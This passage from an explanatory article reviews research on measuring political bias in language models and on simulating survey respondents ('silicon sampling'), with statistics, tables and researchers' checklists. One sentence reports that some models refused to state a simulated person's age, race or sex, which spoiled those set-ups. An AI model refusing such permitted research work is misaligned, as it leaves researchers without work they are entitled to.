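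Both methods avoid the problems that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in the tested model's answers. The model writes text, so it can't favour an option because of its letter. Nobody compares it with a demographic group, so the spread of the group's answers is irrelevant. But part of the difficulty moves to the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the Claude grader scores responses by next-token probability, the same kind of measurement that made the surveys unreliable. GPT-5, which graded a sample by writing out its verdicts, agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. This suggests the grading is consistent, but two models can share a bias. GPT-5 also sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but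 had not done what the prompt asked.

The companies also now measure something different. A model that writes equally good essays for both sides scores well on Anthropic's test, whatever answers it would choose in a survey. That score is more useful than survey answers to someone worried about unfair treatment of users, but it doesn't show whose opinions the model reflects.

Anthropic has kept using its method, and TokenFeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially it promises* reports 2026 scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In an outside test for the Washington Post, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put political questions to several models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and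 DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the neutral texts that the Chalmers researchers got from GPT. The countries, topics and tasks differed, and the Post's test also limited each answer to 30 words, according to AInauten's summary. That limit works somewhat like a forced choice because it leaves little room for a second side. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini included both sides. Free text is closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice letter is, but the results still depend on the test's format.

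Another option is to ask users to judge a model's slant. In work described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and coauthors asked people how slanted they found models' written answers. People considered the answers less biased and of higher quality when the model had been told to be neutral. This method measures perceived slant, which depends on the readers as well as the model.

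### Checks for a survey of a model

Letter probabilities are still cheap to collect, and a researcher who wants to use them can test for most of these faults:

- Ask each question with the options in several orders, and report the results before and after averaging. For a scale such as "a great deal" to "not at all", include the reversed order, which keeps the steps in sequence.
- Score a set of uniform answers in the same way as the model, and report both scores.
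- Subtract each group's score with uniform answers from its score with the model. Suppose one group splits 55–45, another splits 80–20, and the model answers 65–35. The model scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.85 with the second, so it seems closer to the first. Uniform answers score 0.95 and 0.70. The model is therefore 0.05 worse than uniform for the evenly split group and 0.15 better for the other. For a model that is nearly always certain, compare the groups' most common answers as well.
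- Check how answers to different questions go together. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that earlier studies treated the questions as independent, and it proposes a measure of whether the links between them match those in human data.
- Put the same issues to the model as ordinary requests, let it decline or give both sides, and count how often the written answer agrees with the survey response. Vary what the prompt reveals about the person asking, since a lean that changes with the questioner is not a fixed property of the model.

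## Can language models stand in for human respondents?

In the census experiment, the models were not given a person to imitate and saw one question at a time. In a silicon sample, each set of answers must be one that a single person could give. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which each model filled in the whole questionnaire.

### Telling generated questionnaires from real ones

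Each model answered the 25 census questions in order. The prompt included a summary of its earlier answers, so that a simulated person's later answers could fit them. The researchers drew each answer at random according to the model's probabilities. They generated 100,000 questionnaires per model, but only 500 for GPT-4 because of the cost. They mixed these with an equal number of real census records and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. On records it had not seen, the classifier was right more than 90 per cent of the time for every model, with or without the adjustment for option order.

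This accuracy has an exact meaning. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose a classifier labels every questionnaire in a set S as generated. With equal numbers of each kind, its accuracy is

½ P(S | generated) + ½ (1 − P(S | real)) = ½ + ½ (P(S | generated) − P(S | real)).

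The highest possible accuracy for a classifier that tells the two sets of questionnaires apart is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between their distributions. A trained classifier may do worse than that, so 90 per cent accuracy means that TV is at least 0.8. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put it above 0.9, which would require accuracy above 95 per cent. A TV of 0.8 still leaves very little overlap between the two sets.

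The test is demanding because small differences add up over a long questionnaire. If 70 per cent of real people and 50 per cent of simulated ones answer "yes" to a question, a classifier given only that answer is right 60 per cent of the time. With 25 unrelated questions like this, it can reach about 85 per cent by counting the yes answers. A simulated sample could therefore fail the test and still give usable estimates for some questions.

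The researchers also generated answers to the 2016 election survey that Argyle and colleagues had used, in the same interview format. The classifier's accuracy was at least 99 per cent, so TV was at least 0.98. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost, and GPT-4 was the only OpenAI model in the census version. They did not test GPT-3, the model behind Argyle and colleagues' claims, in either version.

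### Predicting an answer and generating a person

Argyle and colleagues' Study 3 gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's real answers and had it produce the twelfth. Generating all twelve is harder. The probability of a complete set of answers is

P(x₁, …, x₁₂) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x₁₂ | x₁, …, x₁₁).

Study 3 tests only predictions like the last factor, where the model is given a person's real answers to the other questions. To generate a whole person, a model has to get every factor right, and an early mistake affects all the later answers. It might correctly predict that a churchgoing strong Republican probably voted for Trump, but still generate too many or too few such people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that predicting answers well does not show that a model can generate realistic respondents.

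Argyle and colleagues have a good reply, since they always took their backstories from real survey participants, and the classifier experiment removes that safeguard. They also say they expect simulated answers to match real ones in their patterns across many people, not person by person. They recommend silicon samples mainly for pilot work before a human survey.

The critique points to their statement that models can be used "prior to or in the absence of human data". This could mean that a researcher has no human answers to a new question, or that nobody has surveyed the population being simulated. In the first case, the researcher can still take backstories from an older survey, and the classifier experiment has little bearing on it. The experiment is more relevant to the second case.

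Argyle and colleagues' appendix includes a better test of their method, a check with "completely synthetic" data in which they measured the links between GPT-3's answers alone. The pattern was again similar to the human one. But GPT-3 had produced each answer from the person's real answers to the other questions. For example, it predicted a person's vote from their real party and their party from their real vote. The link between the two generated answers therefore depends heavily on the real data, and the check does not test whether GPT-3 can generate answers without it.

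The appendix also reports the totals for each question.

| Share of respondents (per cent) | Real | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80.3 | 97.4 |
| Hispanic | 8.9 | 0.1 |
| Male | 48.1 | 75.9 |
| Graduate degree | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| Attends religious services | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| Discusses politics | 86.4 | 89.6 |
| Voted for Clinton | 48.4 | 23.3 |
| Voted for Trump | 43.8 | 24.5 |
| Voted for someone else | 7.8 | 52.3 |

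*Totals from Argyle and colleagues' Study 3. The vote shares are for those who voted.*

These errors are a problem for the theory behind silicon sampling. If GPT-3 gave each person's answers the right probabilities, averaging over real people would produce the right totals. The backstories were real, so the errors must come largely from GPT-3's predictions. Part of the error may come from the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Argyle and colleagues used 0.7, which makes likely answers even more likely. If one of two options has a probability of 80 per cent, this setting raises it to about 88 per cent. But it would also make a rare answer rarer, so it can't explain why over half of the simulated voters chose "someone else".

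Study 3's main measure, Cramér's V, did not reveal these errors because it does not show how common each answer is. Argyle and colleagues also reported a small mean difference, but overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in that mean. The largest difference was 0.24, for the link between interest in politics and discussing it (0.40 among real people, 0.16 in the simulation).

GPT-3 predicted the vote much better in Study 2, where it only had to complete a sentence with a candidate's name. The model and the voters were the same, so the change of format seems to have mattered a lot.

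### How much the set-up matters

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how far the choice of set-up can change a result. The first study used 85 people's answers to two psychological scales, one on whether the world is just and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic details and the number of questions per prompt. The correlation between the scales was 0.26 in the human data and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. With one GPT-3.5 set-up, it was 0.24 at a temperature of 1, −0.18 at 1.5 and zero at 0.5.

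The human correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins split them in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulations were typically off by 0.26. The simulations were therefore roughly as accurate as a survey of about 40 people. But the set-ups that did best on this measure gave the models little or no demographic information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that backstories make the simulations accurate.

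The second study repeated Argyle and colleagues' Study 3 with 500 of the real respondents and 66 set-ups. Cummins correlated the strengths of the links in the human data with those in the simulated data. The original GPT-3 results score 0.72 on this measure, while the new ones ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Another 13 set-ups gave too few usable answers to score, some because the models refused to state a person's age, race or sex. Newer models were not consistently better. The highest score came from GPT-3.5 and the lowest from Llama 3.3 with the original interview prompt. A researcher who tried only one set-up could have concluded either that silicon sampling works or that it doesn't.

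### From too much spread to too little

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models spread their answers too evenly. In recent silicon samples, the answers are usually too concentrated instead. For *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, researchers had GPT-5.4 answer 27 questions about immigration and ethics as each of 2,012 people in Singapore, using 14 facts about each person. They simulated each person 30 times with each of two methods. The slow method sends the model a few questions at a time and resets it after each batch, while the fast method sends the whole questionnaire at once.

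The average answers were off by about 0.4 of a human standard deviation with either method. The spread was much worse. The simulated answers varied less than the human ones on every question, and their standard deviation averaged only 24 per cent of the human figure with the slow method and 23 per cent with the fast one. On eight questions, all the simulated people gave the same answer. Real Singaporeans rated benefit fraud at 2.5 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, but every simulated person chose 1. The fast method, which let the model see the whole questionnaire, cost half as much and was no less accurate overall, but it did not restore the missing variety.

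The change of direction has several likely causes. The critique's main experiments gave the models no backstory, and its most uniform results came from base models. Averaging over answer orders also made the results look more even. Recent studies mostly use instruction-tuned models, give them a person to imitate and collect one written answer at a time. Tuning probably contributes, as text-davinci-003's near-certain answers suggest. But the recent studies changed several things at once, so they don't show how much each one matters.

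Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, examined the effect of the backstory more closely by simulating 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. They compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The facts in the backstory explained 19 per cent of the variation in the real people's answers. In the simulations, the variation explained by these facts was equal to 62 per cent of the human variation with Gemini and 47 per cent with GPT-5-mini. The models answered much as a typical person with that background would, so their answers were only weakly correlated with those of the actual person (0.28 and 0.26).

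People with the same backstory disagree with one another, and a silicon sample needs to include that disagreement. A model that always gave their exact average answer would reproduce only the 19 per cent of the variance that the backstory explains. Its answers would have 44 per cent of the human standard deviation (the square root of 0.19), even though its average for every group was correct.

The reduced spread of simulated answers matters less to someone who only needs averages. Cummins describes work by Hewitt and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The simulated and real effects correlated at 0.85, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters, although it tended to exaggerate the effects. This is some of the best evidence for using silicon samples in pilot work, where researchers often want to find out which version of a message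 is worth testing on people.

### Do simulated respondents resemble real people?

A sample can have the right totals for every question and still consist of implausible people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested this with 100 questions from each of two US surveys. They treated each person's answers as a point and measured the distance from every real person to the nearest simulated one. Their respondent coverage gap is

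RCG = d₉₅(real to simulated) / d₉₅(real to other real),

where d₉₅ is the distance that 95 per cent of the real people fall within. A value of 1 means that the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another human sample would be.

They compared six language models with two simple statistical methods. One draws each answer independently from the real totals, so a simulated person's answers are unrelated. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the links between answers to pairs of questions.

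| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with corrected totals | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

*Respondent coverage gap found by Kumagae and Kaneko. Lower is better.*

All six models did worse than drawing every answer independently. The comparison favours the statistical methods, which used the answers of the people they were trying to match, while the models had only demographic facts and up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. When Kumagae and Kaneko gave the models all the earlier answers, every model improved, and two beat independent drawing on one survey. Some larger models and higher reasoning settings also narrowly beat that baseline on the election survey.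 None of the variations tested beat the copula.

Many recent silicon samples have too little variety, but not all do. Llama 3.3 70B and two other models mostly produced typical people and left out unusual ones. On the election survey, the remaining three models, including GPT-5.4-nano, generated people who were unusually far from any real respondent.

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, ran a test closer to what Argyle and colleagues did. They gave three open models five demographic facts about a person and that person's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 Taiwanese election survey, then had the models predict the person's answers to 14 other questions. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 per cent for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines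 many decision trees, reached 58.3 per cent after training on about 960 other participants.

Ku and colleagues stress that Qwen came within about six points of the random forest without any such training. But their prompts included the overall distribution of answers to each question, so 46.6 per cent is the fairer baseline. Qwen exceeded it by 5.5 points, while the random forest exceeded it by 11.7. The models did well when asked which party would best improve welfare, where a person's own party is a strong clue to the answer. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, they averaged 23 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the random forest.

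Other prediction methods also lose some of the variation in people's answers. In this study, the random forest's predictions had 72 per cent of the human standard deviation, while those of the two better language models had about 85 per cent. Any method that picks the most likely answer for each person tends to leave out the unlikely ones. Qwen and the models it was compared with kept far more variety than GPT-5.4 did in Singapore, perhaps because they had the overall distributions and 28 real answers from each person.

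### Attempts at repair

Giving a model detailed data about a person has not made it answer much like that person. In 19 studies cited by Suchecki and Florès, Peng and colleagues built simulated "twins" of real individuals from such data, and the twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they copied. Asking the model again does not help much either, because Suchecki and Florès found that the variation between repeated runs was only 12 per cent of the human variation that the backstory left unexplained.

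Researchers can instead ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option, which avoids losing variation by collecting one typical answer after another. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), found that models described a group's opinions more accurately than they simulated them. But percentages for separate questions do not show which answers the same person would give, so they cannot replace a full set of respondents.

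Fine-tuning, or training a model further on real survey results, is more ambitious. Cummins notes that Suh and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict distributions of public opinion and found that the models could simulate them accurately. This method requires collecting human answers first. It also trains models to match the distribution of answers to each question, and Kumagae and Kaneko did not test whether it produces more realistic simulated respondents.

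They corrected the totals by adjusting each model's answers until every question had the same distribution as in the human data, which is the best that a repair aimed at single questions could achieve. All six models then did better than independent answers, so the models had learned something about which opinions go together. They still did worse than the copula, which used no information about politics beyond the survey data.

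Cummins suggests choosing a set-up by testing it on part of a human sample and then checking it on the rest. This failed badly in the study with 85 people: the chosen set-up matched the correlation in the first half almost exactly (0.169 against 0.165), but in the second half it gave −0.02 when the real value was 0.357. With the 500 election survey participants, the chosen set-up scored 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second. So the procedure can work, but only for a researcher who already has a fairly large human sample on the same subject.
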